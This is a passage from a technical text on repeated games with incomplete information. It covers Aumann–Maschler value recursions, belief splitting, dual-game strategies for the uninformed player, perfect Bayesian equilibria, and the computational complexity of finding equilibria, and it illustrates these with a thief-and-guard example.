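If chance draws a new valuation in every round, the seller learns nothing from a refusal. The hard cases are those in which the valuation changes only sometimes. Suppose that after each round the valuation stays the same with probability 0.8 and chance otherwise draws a new one uniformly between 0 and 1. Buyers still follow a cut-off, because the copying argument still works. But after a refusal at a cut-off of 0.8, the seller's belief about the next round's valuation has a density of 1.2 below 0.8 and 0.2 above. If the next cut-off is 0.9, the density after a second refusal has three levels. Describing the belief can take one more number in each round, and the belief is no longer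 a scaled copy of the prior, so the recursion for *m*ₙ fails.

If the seller offers a new unit in every round and the buyer's valuation stays the same, buying no longer ends the game, so the seller has to form beliefs after acceptances as well as refusals. A buyer may refuse early units to bluff a low valuation and get lower prices later. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) contrasts this problem with the case where the buyer's valuation is drawn anew each round.

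## Zero-sum games with one informed player

A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale, and many of the equilibria in bargaining differ only in how they divide that gain. In a zero-sum game there is no such gain, because whatever one player wins, the other loses. The earlier game between the thief and the guard is of this kind, since the guard loses whatever the thief gains. Only the thief knows which room's safe the tools can open. These are the thief's gains on each night:

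| Thief tries | Unwatched room | Gain with tools for room 1 | Gain with tools for room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | Room 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Room 1 | Room 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 2 | Room 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 2 | Room 2 | 0 | 1 |

This game has no belief-based equilibrium when it lasts two nights, but backward induction over beliefs still gives the thief's expected gain for any number of nights.

By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the largest expected payoff that one player can guarantee in a finite zero-sum game equals the smallest to which the opponent can hold that player. This payoff is called the value of the game. Every equilibrium yields exactly the value, because a player who got less would switch to the strategy that guarantees it, and an opponent who gave up more would switch to the strategy that limits the payoff to it. Backward induction therefore has to record only one number for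 each belief and number of remaining rounds, whereas the beer-quiche game has several equilibrium payoffs. The value is also continuous in the prior, because a small change in the prior changes the expected payoff from any pair of strategies only slightly.

The informed player's equilibrium payoff is unique only when averaged over types. With one night left and a belief of 1/2, the guard can leave room 1 unwatched with any probability *y*. A thief with tools for room 1 then gets *y* and a thief with tools for room 2 gets 1 − *y*, so the average is always 1/2. The recursion for general payoffs has to track each type's payoff, but in a zero-sum game the average is enough.

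### The recursion for the value

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced these repeated games in the 1960s. Let *u*(*k*, *i*, *j*) be the informed player's payoff in one round, so that the uninformed player gets −*u*(*k*, *i*, *j*). Let *V*ₙ(*p*) be the value of the total payoff over the last *n* rounds at belief *p*, with *V*₀ = 0, and let *P*(*i*) be the total probability of the move *i*. Then *V*ₙ(*p*) is the maximum, over all σ, of

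[the minimum over *j* of the sum over *k* and *i* of *p*(*k*) × σ(*i* | *k*) × *u*(*k*, *i*, *j*)] + [the sum over *i* of *P*(*i*) × *V*ₙ₋₁(*F*(*p*, σ, *i*))]

As before, *F* is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the move *i*.

The informed player can guarantee this much by playing the maximising σ now and, after the move *i*, a strategy that guarantees *V*ₙ₋₁ at the new belief. It can compute that belief because it knows σ. It cannot guarantee more, because an opponent who knew its whole strategy could choose the *j* that minimises the current payoff, compute the same belief, and reply optimally from there on.

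If the game lasts one night, the thief goes to the room that the tools open, and the guard watches the room that they are more likely to open. If *p* is the probability that they open room 1, then the value *V*₁(*p*) is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is 1/2 at *p* = 1/2.

For two nights at *p* = 1/2, suppose each type tries the right room on the first night with probability *x*. Lopsided plans cannot do better, because the expression is concave in the thief's probabilities, so averaging a plan with its mirror image never lowers it. The first night brings *x*/2 whichever room the guard leaves unwatched. If *x* is at least 1/2, the belief in the room just tried rises to *x*, and the second night is worth 1 − *x*. The total is

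*x*/2 + 1 − *x* = 1 − *x*/2

The total is largest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. For *x* below 1/2, it is 3*x*/2, which is smaller. The average value per night is therefore 3/8, and the thief reaches it by ignoring the tools on the first night. Using them that night would gain half a unit for every unit lost on the second.

### Why the thief may choose the belief

In this calculation, the belief changes with *x*. The same approach gave the weak type in the beer and quiche game a payoff of 1.66 instead of the correct 1, because it allowed the informed player to commit publicly to its probabilities. The general recursion therefore holds the update rule fixed while checking each type's move.

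In a zero-sum game, a player gains nothing by publicly committing to a strategy. A player who announces a strategy and then faces the best reply gets the largest guaranteed payoff, which by the minimax theorem is the value of the game. The commitment game therefore has the same value as the original, and the recursion can solve whichever is easier.

The commitment game and the original game do not have the same strategies, as Sorin (2010) points out in *Zero-Sum Repeated Games*. In the commitment game, the guard knows that the first attempt was random, so any choice is a best reply on the second night. In the original game, if the guard tossed a coin on both nights, the thief would do better by going to the right room both times, for a total of 1 instead of 3/4.

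### Splitting the belief

As in the market game, the average of the new beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, is the old belief. For each type *k*, *P*(*i*) times the new probability of *k* is *p*(*k*) × σ(*i* | *k*), and summed over *i* these products equal *p*(*k*). The beliefs therefore form a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value.

Conversely, the informed player can produce any set of new beliefs whose weighted average is *p*. Renault (2018) calls this the splitting lemma in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. To reach belief *p*ₛ with probability λₛ, type *k* chooses signal *s* with probability λₛ × *p*ₛ(*k*) ÷ *p*(*k*).

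Suppose the thief wants to move a belief of 0.4 to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and to 0.25 with probability 0.4. A thief with tools for room 1 must then try room 1 with probability 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, and a thief with tools for room 2 must try it with probability 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. This is the best first move with two nights left. The thief's expected payoff is 0.3 on the first night and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4 on the second, for a total of 0.7.

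Splitting also explains why *V*ₙ is concave in *p*, meaning that a line segment between two points of its graph never lies above the graph. The informed player can privately draw *s* with the probabilities above and then play the strategy that is optimal at *p*ₛ. This earns at least the average of the values *V*ₙ(*p*ₛ) against any opponent, so *V*ₙ(*p*) is at least that average.

The concavity of *V*ₙ reflects the value of secrecy to the thief. If the guard learned the type, the thief would get nothing, since *V*ₙ(0) = *V*ₙ(1) = 0. In the recursion, concavity makes the second bracket largest when the move reveals nothing. The informed player therefore weighs the immediate gain from using its information against the later loss from revealing it.

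### Straight pieces and a linear program

The value of a finite game has a simple shape as well. Ponssard and Sorin, in *The LP Formulation of Finite Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information*, obtain it from a linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. Let *i* and *j* now stand for complete plans for all *n* rounds, and *u*(*k*, *i*, *j*) for the total payoff. The trick is to choose the joint probabilities α(*k*, *i*) = *p*(*k*) × σ(*i* | *k*) instead of σ itself. The informed player then maximises a number *v* subject to

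- for every *j*, the sum of α(*k*, *i*) × *u*(*k*, *i*, *j*) over all *k* and *i* is at least *v*
- for every *k*, the sum of α(*k*, *i*) over all *i* is *p*(*k*)
- no α(*k*, *i*) is negative

The dual of this linear program has the same optimal value. In it, the uninformed player chooses a probability τ(*j*) for each plan *j* and a ceiling *x*(*k*) on the payoff of each type *k*. The player minimises the sum of *p*(*k*) × *x*(*k*), subject to the condition that no plan *i* earns type *k* more than *x*(*k*) against τ.

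The belief *p* does not appear in the dual's constraints, so the possible ceilings are the same for every belief. They form a polyhedron, and for each *p* the best choice is at one of its corners. Each corner gives a payoff that is linear in *p*, so the value is the minimum of finitely many linear functions and is therefore concave and piecewise linear.

With one night left, the corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the first number is the ceiling for tools that open room 1. With two nights left they are (2, 0), (1, 1/2), (1/2, 1) and (0, 2), so

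*V*₂(*p*) = the smallest of 2*p*, (1 + *p*)/2, 1 − *p*/2 and 2 − 2*p*

At *p* = 0.4 this gives 0.7, as above. With a third night, there are seven corners. Listing complete plans is practical only for very small games, and linear programs over whole game trees avoid the need to list them.

The program relies on the informed player being able to act differently depending on its type. If both types had to behave alike, *p* would multiply the unknown probabilities in the constraints and could not be moved to the right-hand side, so the value of that restricted game need not be piecewise linear in *p*.

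### Long games

To see what happens as the number of rounds grows, suppose the informed player ignores its type in every round. The payoff in each round is then the average over types, the sum of *p*(*k*) × *u*(*k*, *i*, *j*) over *k*. Let *g*(*p*) be the value of one such round. The thief's average payoff is *p* for trying room 1 when it is unwatched, 1 − *p* for trying room 2 when it is unwatched, and 0 for trying a watched room. Trying room 1 with probability 1 − *p* makes the guard indifferent between the rooms and gives the thief *g*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 at *p* = 1/2.

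By ignoring the tools until the last night and then using them, the thief gets an average of 1/4 + 1/(4*T*) over *T* nights. This is optimal for up to three nights, but with four nights it pays to reveal a little at the start:

| Nights | Total value at *p* = 1/2 | Average per night | Chance that the thief first tries the right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.375 | 1/2 |
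| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | any from 1/2 to 2/3 |
| 4 | 9/7 | 0.321 | 4/7 |

The row for three nights follows from *V*₂. If *x* is between 1/2 and 2/3, the total is *x*/2 + *V*₂(*x*) = *x*/2 + (1 − *x*/2) = 1. The average value never rises as the number of rounds increases, and here it falls towards 1/4.

In other games, silence is not the best long-run policy. Renault gives an example in which the uninformed player has three columns to choose from:

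| Row | Type a: left, middle, right | Type b: left, middle, right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

At *p* = 1/2, the informed player gets 0 per round by revealing nothing, because the right column averages 0 in both rows. Revealing everything also gives 0 in the long run, because the opponent then plays middle against type a and left against type b. The informed player can get at least 1 per round by revealing only part of the information. Suppose type a picks the top row with probability 3/4, type b picks it with probability 1/4, and each then plays its chosen row forever. After top, the belief in type a is 3/4, and the three columns give 3, 1 and 1 on average. After bottom, the belief is 1/4, and they give 1, 3 and 1.

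In general, the informed player can split the belief once and then ignore its type. The best result over all splits of a belief *p* is cav *g*(*p*), where cav *g* is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *g*. Aumann and Maschler proved that the average value approaches cav *g*(*p*) as the number of rounds grows. In the three-column game, *g*(1/2) = 0 and cav *g*(1/2) = 1. In the thief's game, *g* is concave, so the limit is *g*(1/2) = 1/4.

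The proof also bounds the error. Let *M* be the largest absolute payoff in a round. For *T* rounds, the average value lies between cav *g*(*p*) and

cav *g*(*p*) + *M* × (the sum over *k* of √(*p*(*k*)(1 − *p*(*k*)))) ÷ √*T*

The upper limit comes from considering an opponent who knows the informed player's strategy and in each round plays optimally in the averaged game at the current belief. The informed player can then get more than *g* only by letting its move depend on its type. The extra gain in a round is at most *M* times the expected absolute change in the belief, summed over types. Since the belief is a martingale, its expected squared changes add up to at most *p*(*k*)(1 − *p*(*k*)) for each type, however long the game lasts. The expected absolute changes over *T* rounds therefore add up to at most √*T* times the square root of that amount, and dividing by *T* bounds the average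 extra gain per round. The expected value of *g* at the changing beliefs is at most cav *g*(*p*), because those beliefs average *p*.

For the thief at *p* = 1/2, the bound is 1/√*T*. It is loose in short games. After four nights it allows an error of 0.5, but the true error is 0.07. Over 10,000 nights it guarantees an average within 0.01 of 1/4. In some games the error does shrink at the rate 1/√*T*. Bernard De Meyer, in *Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem* (1996), traces the normal density in the 1/√*T* term to the central limit theorem.

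### A strategy for the uninformed player

The recursion gives an optimal strategy for the informed player but not for the opponent. The guard sees which room the thief tried but not how likely each type was to try it, so the guard cannot compute the belief. If the guard instead assumed that the thief plays the optimal σ, the belief would stay at 1/2 on both nights and every choice would look equally good, including leaving room 1 unwatched twice. A thief with tools for room 1 would gain 2 from that, and the average over the two types would be 1 instead of 3/4.

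De Meyer's solution is a second game, called the dual game. In it, the informed player picks its own type but pays a fee *z*(*k*) for picking *k*. If the uninformed player can hold the value of the dual game to zero, no type can earn more than its fee in the original game. The fees are therefore ceilings like those in the linear program. The values of the two games determine each other. If *W*ₙ(*z*) is the value of the dual game, then

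- *W*ₙ(*z*) = the maximum over *p* of [*V*ₙ(*p*) − the sum of *p*(*k*) × *z*(*k*)]
- *V*ₙ(*p*) = the minimum over *z* of [*W*ₙ(*z*) + the sum of *p*(*k*) × *z*(*k*)]

Sorin derives the recursion for the dual game. In terms of total payoffs, it is

*W*ₙ(*z*) = the minimum over τ of the maximum over *i* of *W*ₙ₋₁(*z* − *m*(*i*))

Here *m*(*i*) lists each type's expected payoff from move *i* against τ, which for type *k* is the sum of τ(*j*) × *u*(*k*, *i*, *j*) over *j*. After seeing *i*, the uninformed player subtracts these payoffs from the ceilings and continues with the remainders. This update requires only the observed move and the player's own probabilities, not σ.

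Suppose there are two nights and each type has a ceiling of 3/4. If the guard leaves room 1 unwatched with probability *y* on the first night, the remaining ceilings are (3/4 − *y*, 3/4) after an attempt on room 1 and (3/4, *y* − 1/4) after an attempt on room 2. On the last night the guard can hold the two types to any nonnegative ceilings that add up to at least 1. The first pair therefore requires *y* to be at most 1/2 and the second requires it to be at least 1/2, so *y* = 1/2. After an attempt on room 1 the ceilings are (1/4, 3/4), and the guard leaves room 1 unwatched with probability 1/4. After an attempt on room 2 the ceilings are (3/4, 1/4), and the probability is 3/4. No belief-based strategy could produce these equilibrium choices, because the belief is 1/2 in both cases.

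The starting ceilings are the coefficients of a linear function that touches *V*ₙ at the prior and is never below *V*ₙ (Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton, 2014, *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*). At *p* = 1/2, where *V*₂ has a kink, both (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) qualify, and so does any mixture of the two, such as (3/4, 3/4). At *p* = 0.4, only (1, 1/2) qualifies.

Engineers have adopted the method. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017) negates the ceilings to get the starting vector, which it calls the initial regret. In *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017), which treats discounted games, the main attraction is that the uninformed player needs to remember only a fixed-size vector, however long the game has lasted.

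For very long games, the guard can use a simpler rule based on a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956. The guard records what each type of thief would have earned per night so far and compares each average with a ceiling of 1/4. If only one type is above the ceiling, the guard watches that type's room. If both are above it, the guard leaves room 1 unwatched with a probability equal to the second type's share of the total excess. Renault shows that rules of this kind hold the average payoff to cav *g*(*p*) plus an error of order 1/√*T*, the same order as in the bound above.

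If both players have private types, neither can use the recursion for the value to find an optimal strategy, because each would need the other's strategy to compute the beliefs. *Duality and optimal strategies in the finitely repeated zero-sum games*, by De Meyer and Marino, notes that the usual proof of the formula shows that the players cannot do better than the value, but not how they can secure it. The paper constructs optimal strategies from dual games when the two types are independent. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton extend the construction to correlated types, where the dual game needs an extra weight parameter for a recursive formula to hold.

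### From a value to an equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, any pair of optimal strategies is a Nash equilibrium, but it need not be part of a PBE. Suppose the guard can also fall asleep, which leaves both rooms unwatched. Sleeping never helps the guard, so the value over two nights stays at 3/4. Let the thief try a random room on the first night. On the second night, the thief tries a random room again if the guard slept on the first, and otherwise goes to the right room. If the guard sleeps on the first night, this thief earns 1/2 that night and at least 1/4 on the next, so the strategy still guarantees 3/4. But it is not sequentially rational, because after the guard has slept, going to the right room on the second night would earn 1/2 on average.

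Similarly, if the informed player wastes a move, the remaining ceilings are higher than they need to be, and a strategy for the uninformed player that only keeps payoffs within them may fail to exploit the mistake.

The recursion also leaves some beliefs undetermined. A move *i* that σ never uses has *P*(*i*) = 0, so the belief after it does not affect the value. Renault lets this belief be arbitrary, as do Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton. In the three-column game, an informed player who has settled on the top row never plays bottom, so the value does not determine what the opponent should believe if bottom is played anyway.

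A PBE has to fill these gaps. The rest of a PBE is a PBE of the remaining game, which is also zero-sum, so the informed player's average payoff at the current belief must be *V*ₙ(*p*). We can therefore compute these average payoffs at every belief before searching for strategies. We still have to find moves for each type that are optimal after every history, along with beliefs that support them.

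In some games the problem of surprises disappears. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight* (De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski, November 2026) constructs a PBE for a game in continuous time. Two players watch a quantity that moves at random between 0 and 1, and either can stop the game at any moment. One player then pays the other an amount that rises with the quantity and is larger if the payer stops the game, so each would rather let the other stop. Only the payer knows from the start whether the quantity will leave the interval at 0 or at 1.

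If the quantity will leave at 0, the payer never stops. If it will leave at 1, the payer stops at random, but only at the start or when the quantity reaches a new high. Each new high that passes without a stop makes the receiver more confident that the quantity will leave at 0. The receiver stops once the quantity falls below a threshold that depends on the highest level so far, and the payer then pays the smaller amount. The receiver's belief depends only on the current level and the highest level so far, which makes the equilibrium computable.

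Any visible deviation ends this game, so no player ever has to form a belief after one. De Angelis and colleagues can therefore define PBE by requiring optimal play only from combinations of level and belief that can arise in equilibrium. Foresight also benefits the payer. If the payment is the current level when the payer stops and a fixed fraction of it when the receiver stops, the value of the game is the starting level without foresight and strictly lower with it.

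## How the computation grows with rounds, types and hidden moves

The games so far had few rounds, few types or a structure that reduced the belief to one number. Most games have none of these advantages. The computation grows with the number of public histories, the number of types, the difficulty of solving a single round and the amount that players can hide from each other. A method that removes one of these sources of growth often makes another worse.

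### Counting histories

In a ten-round game where both players choose between two moves at the same time and one player has two possible types, each round has four outcomes, so 4⁹ = 262,144 public histories can lead to round 10. Over all ten rounds, the uninformed player has 349,525 information sets, and the informed player has twice as many because it also knows its type. An assessment contains one move probability for each information set and one belief for each of the uninformed player's information sets, about 1.4 million numbers. With twenty rounds, about 275 billion public histories lead to the last round.

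Searching over complete plans takes far more computation. A plan for the uninformed player picks one of two moves at each of that player's 349,525 information sets, so the number of plans has more than 105,000 digits. Vasal and colleagues describe a PBE as a fixed point in the strategies and beliefs of all rounds at once, and call this problem intractable because the number of histories grows exponentially with time.

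### Counting beliefs

The backward pass avoids this growth by solving each round for every belief instead of for every history. A belief about two types is one number between 0 and 1. In steps of 0.01, it has 101 possible values, so a ten-round game needs 1,010 stage problems and a twenty-round game needs 2,020.

Additional types are much more expensive than additional rounds. A grid point for *K* types distributes 100 hundredths among them, and the number of ways to do so is (99 + *K*)! ÷ (100! × (*K* − 1)!). A coarser grid helps, but not for long:

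| Types | Grid points in steps of 0.01 | In steps of 0.05 | In steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 21 | 11 |
| 3 | 5,151 | 231 | 66 |
| 5 | 4.6 million | 10,626 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 4.3 trillion | 10 million | 92,378 |

With ten types and the finest of these grids, storing one value for each type and one for the uninformed player at each grid point would take about 375 terabytes per round.

Short games with many types have fewer public histories than belief grid points. With five types and grid steps of 0.01, this is true for games of fewer than 14 rounds, counting the grid points for all rounds together. With ten types, it is true for games of up to 24 rounds. However, these counts understate the relative difficulty of solving over histories, because the analyst must solve for all of them together, whereas the belief grid splits the work into small separate problems.

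From a given prior, play can reach only a few of the grid's beliefs. Only the informed player's moves change *p*, so at most 2⁹ = 512 beliefs can occur in round 10. But these beliefs depend on the strategies in rounds 1 to 9, which the backward pass has not yet computed when it reaches round 10.

Some games have a structure that makes a grid unnecessary. In bargaining with uniform, unchanging valuations, one number was enough for infinitely many types.

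### What rounding does to an equilibrium

Bayes' rule rarely produces a belief that lies exactly on the grid, so the analyst has to round it. In zero-sum games this does little harm because the value is continuous. In the game between the thief and the guard, rounding to steps of 0.01 moves the belief by at most 0.005. This changes the value of *m* remaining nights by at most 0.005 × *m*, because those nights are worth between 0 and *m* to either type of thief. Over ten nights the errors add up to at most 0.005 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 0.225, compared with a total value of at least 2.5. Halving the step halves this bound on the error.

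Rounding can destroy an equilibrium when continuation values jump. Take the chain store with *a* = 3/2, *b* = 1/2 and four rounds left, and suppose a firm enters when the belief that the incumbent is strong is 0.1. In the exact solution, the weak incumbent fights with probability 7/9, so a fight raises the belief to the next cut-off, 0.125. There, the rest of the game is worth exactly 1 to the weak incumbent, which offsets the 1 it loses by fighting.

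The grid has no point at 0.125. At a belief of 0.12, the next entrant comes in and the rest of the game is worth 0 to the weak incumbent. At 0.13, the entrant stays out and the rest is worth 3/2. If the belief after a fight rounds to 0.13 or more, the weak incumbent always fights, so the belief stays at 0.1, which is too low. If it rounds to 0.12 or less, the weak incumbent never fights, so a fight would show that the incumbent is strong and raise the belief to 1, which is too high. The rounded game therefore has no stage fixed point at a belief of 0.1, although the original game has one.

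Interpolating between grid points solves this problem. If the value rises linearly from 0 at a belief of 0.12 to 3/2 at 0.13, it equals 1 at about 0.1267. The weak incumbent can reach that belief by fighting with probability 0.766 instead of 0.778. The result is only an approximate equilibrium. An entrant has to enter a third of the time to keep the incumbent indifferent, but at this belief it expects a fight with probability 0.507, so its expected payoff from entering is about 0.007 lower than from staying out.

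Errors are larger where the important beliefs are closer together than the grid points. In the chain-store game the cut-offs are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and those for eight or more rounds left are below 0.005. A prior of 0.001 rounds to 0, and at a belief of 0 every entrant comes in. But in the exact solution of a 100-round game with that prior, the first 91 entrants stay out.

A finer grid only moves this problem to smaller priors. A better grid has points at the cut-offs, and in the chain-store game one new point per round is enough. In general the analyst does not know the cut-offs in advance and has to locate the jumps in each round before solving the round played before it.

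### Solving a single round

Each grid point requires a stage fixed point. One way to find it is to guess which moves each type uses, as in beer and quiche. A player with two moves has three possible patterns, since they can use either move or both, and a player with three moves has seven. With five types, three moves for each type and three for the uninformed player, there are 7⁶ = 117,649 combinations to check at one belief, or about 540 billion per round on a grid with steps of 0.01. Each combination gives a system of equations that is nonlinear because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observed move.

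The search may find several solutions at the same grid point. In beer and quiche, both pooling outcomes exist at each of the 49 grid points strictly between 0.5 and 1, so choosing one outcome at each point can produce 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, tables for one round. The players' incentives to raise or lower the belief in the previous round depend on which table is used.

A solution that works at the end of the game can make an earlier round unsolvable, as it could in the chain store and in the breakfast game with a public run. An algorithm that stores one solution per belief may therefore have to go back and replace a stored solution.

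The alternative is to store all equilibrium payoffs at every belief, but this also requires a very large table. With two types, a combination of payoffs consists of three numbers, one for each type and one for the uninformed player. If each number lies between 0 and 3 and the analyst records it in steps of 0.01, there are 301³, or about 27 million, combinations to mark as possible or impossible at each belief. With 101 beliefs, that makes about 2.8 billion entries per round.

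### From one hidden type to hidden moves

If both players have two possible types and chance draws them independently, the public belief is a pair of numbers. With 101 grid values for each number, the grid has 101² = 10,201 points. The analyst can still update the two numbers separately.

When the players' types are correlated, a separate probability for each player's type no longer describes the belief. Suppose two firms own neighbouring plots that may contain oil. Both plots are rich with probability 0.4, both are poor with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. The belief now takes three numbers to describe, and a grid with steps of 0.01 has 176,851 points. Each firm's belief about its neighbour also depends on its own type, since a firm thinks the neighbouring plot is rich with probability 0.8 if its own plot is rich and 0.2 if its own plot is poor.

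Suppose firm 2 always drills if its plot is rich and drills half the time if its plot is poor. When firm 2 drills, the public belief that firm 1's plot is rich rises from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6, although firm 1 has done nothing. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions do not cover this case because they assume independent types.

Letting types change does not enlarge the table if each player's type changes independently of the other's and everyone sees all moves, because only the current types then matter. But suppose two firms' costs both depend on a changing fuel price that neither can observe. A firm's past costs then help it predict its rival's current cost, so its whole record matters. With two cost levels, each firm has one of 1,024 possible records after ten rounds, and the public belief is a distribution over more than a million pairs of records. Ouyang and colleagues say that round-by-round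 methods exist only for special classes of games because private information grows in this way.

When moves are hidden, the incumbent's belief about the entrant's type is no longer public. Suppose a strong entrant advertises in every round, a weak one never does, and the prior probability that the entrant is strong is 1/2. The incumbent sees only a private report of whether the entrant advertised, which is correct with probability 0.8. After one round, the incumbent believes that the entrant is strong with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the report, and the entrant does not know which.

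The entrant therefore needs a belief about the incumbent's belief. After two rounds, a strong entrant that has advertised twice thinks that the incumbent's *p* is 0.94 with probability 0.64, 0.5 with probability 0.32 and 0.06 with probability 0.04. If it had skipped one round of advertising, it would assign different probabilities to these beliefs, and the incumbent would not know about the skipped round. If the entrant also sees the incumbent's replies only through private reports, the incumbent has to estimate what the entrant thinks the incumbent believes, and so on.

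In a finite game, the analyst can stop this regress by listing everything each player might privately know. With two moves and two possible reports per round, each player has one of 4⁹ = 262,144 possible private records after nine rounds. The analyst then needs a probability for every pair of records, about 69 billion pairs for each type of entrant. The earlier ten-round game had as many public histories as one player has possible records here, but both players knew which history had occurred.

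Regular disclosure limits the growth. In their paper on hidden actions, Ouyang and colleagues consider a special case where the players see each other's moves immediately and each other's private observations after *d* rounds, so only the most recent observations are private. With two possible observations per round and *d* = 3, each player has eight possible private records, so there are 64 pairs, however long the game lasts. For games without such disclosure, Ouyang and colleagues compress each private record into whatever still matters for decisions. They also point out that each player's problem would be difficult even without an opponent, because the player has to act without seeing the full state of the world.

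### The size of a game

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input, measured in symbols. The input size of a game depends heavily on how the game is described. The rules of the ten-round game with two types fit into 18 numbers: 16 payoffs for a single round, the prior and the number of rounds. Its tree has about 2.1 million endings. The number of entries in a table of payoffs for all complete plans would have more than 100,000 digits. If an algorithm's running time is proportional to the size of the tree, it grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

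The results below use these classes of problems, where polynomial means bounded by a fixed power of the input size:

| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| P | Problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time |
| NP | Yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time |
| PPAD | Searches for the other end of a path, when one end is known |
| FIXPₐ | Approximations, to any requested precision, of a fixed point of a function built from arithmetic, maximum and minimum |
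| PSPACE | Problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory |
| NEXP | Like NP, but the proof and the time to check it may be exponentially long |

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class.

### Finding any equilibrium

Ordinary backward induction finds an equilibrium in polynomial time in a tree with perfect information. Linear programming also does so in a two-player zero-sum tree with hidden types and moves, if the players have perfect recall. Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, attributes this linear programming result to Koller and Megiddo. Without perfect recall, the problem is NP-hard even for one player.

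Refined equilibria of two-player zero-sum trees can also be computed in polynomial time. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) describes the general method, which Farina, Gatti and Sandholm published in 2018. The method solves a linear program in which every move has at least a small probability, then finds the limit of the solutions as that probability goes to zero. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) gives an algorithm for two-player trees but proves it correct only for zero-sum games.

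The zero-sum condition makes an equilibrium easier to compute only when there are exactly two independent players. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) considers two teams of two players, where one team gains what the other loses. Teammates share a payoff but choose independently. Finding an equilibrium to high precision is PPAD-complete even in these small games.

With general payoffs, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players. PPAD is defined by a search problem in which arrows connect points, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. One given point has an arrow out but none in, so a path starts there. The number of points is finite, so the path must end, and the task is to find an end. Labels of *n* binary digits allow 2ⁿ points, and a short program computes the neighbours of any point. No known general method avoids following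 the path, which can be exponentially long in *n*.

The 1964 Lemke–Howson algorithm finds an equilibrium of a two-player payoff table by following a path from an artificial starting point, which is why the problem fits in the class PPAD. In 2006 Chen and Deng proved that it is PPAD-complete. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player tree with perfect recall is also PPAD-complete, because algorithms from the 1990s follow a similar path without first converting the tree into a table. Methods for finding sequential equilibria also follow such a path. Every sequential equilibrium is a PBE and every PBE is a Nash equilibrium, so finding one PBE of a two-player tree is exactly as hard as finding one Nash equilibrium.

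This difficulty arises even without a hidden type. A one-round game in which both players know everything is an ordinary payoff table, so the hard cases include the stage problem at a belief of 0 or 1 in the last round. The difficulty grows with the number of moves per round. A long game with two types and two moves has small stage problems, and is difficult because of the jumps, the missing solutions and the choice among many solutions.

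### Refinements and more players

Stricter off-path requirements usually do not change the complexity class. *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) proved PPAD-completeness for one refinement of sequential equilibrium in two-player game trees. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for proper equilibrium, which had been open for about two decades. In a proper equilibrium, players may make mistakes, but they are far less likely to make mistakes that lower their payoff more.

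Zhang and colleagues compute a proper equilibrium without sorting all of a player's plans by payoff, which is infeasible when the number of plans has 105,000 digits. In the simplest case, a player makes *d* independent yes-or-no decisions, where "yes" is always a mistake. The algorithm only needs to sort the *d* mistakes by how much payoff they lose and give them the probabilities ε, ε², ε³ and so on, starting with the smallest loss. Some distribution over the 2ᵈ plans then gives the mistakes these probabilities and makes plans that lose more payoff rarer in the required way, and the algorithm never has to compute that distribution explicitly.

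Equilibrium refinements do not always fall into the same complexity class. Zhang and colleagues also prove that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard in polytope games, where each player's strategy set is a region defined by linear constraints. Game trees are a special case with enough extra structure to keep the problem in PPAD.

Some games with three or more players have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which cannot be written exactly as fractions. Computing a strategy within a requested distance of a true equilibrium is then FIXPₐ-complete. Etessami proved this for sequential equilibrium, including its beliefs, and for several stricter concepts, so approximating them is no harder in complexity terms than approximating a Nash equilibrium. A chain store facing twenty separate competitors is a game with more than two players, but its special structure makes it solvable by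 hand.

Finding strategies from which neither player can gain more than a small amount by deviating is a different task, which is PPAD-complete. Such strategies can be far from every true equilibrium unless the permitted gain is extremely small. This matters for beliefs because a small change in the probability of a rare move can completely change the belief that follows it.

Checking a proposed equilibrium can also be hard. *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (Miltersen, 2008) shows that with three players it is NP-hard to decide whether a given Nash equilibrium survives small mistakes by the players, and suggests that this is arguably a defect of the concept. The test is easy for two-player games written as payoff tables, because an equilibrium passes exactly when no player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Checking whether an equilibrium is proper is NP-hard even with two players. Konicki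 and colleagues chose Bonanno's version of PBE partly because its consistency condition is easier to check than Kreps and Wilson's.

### Finding a particular equilibrium

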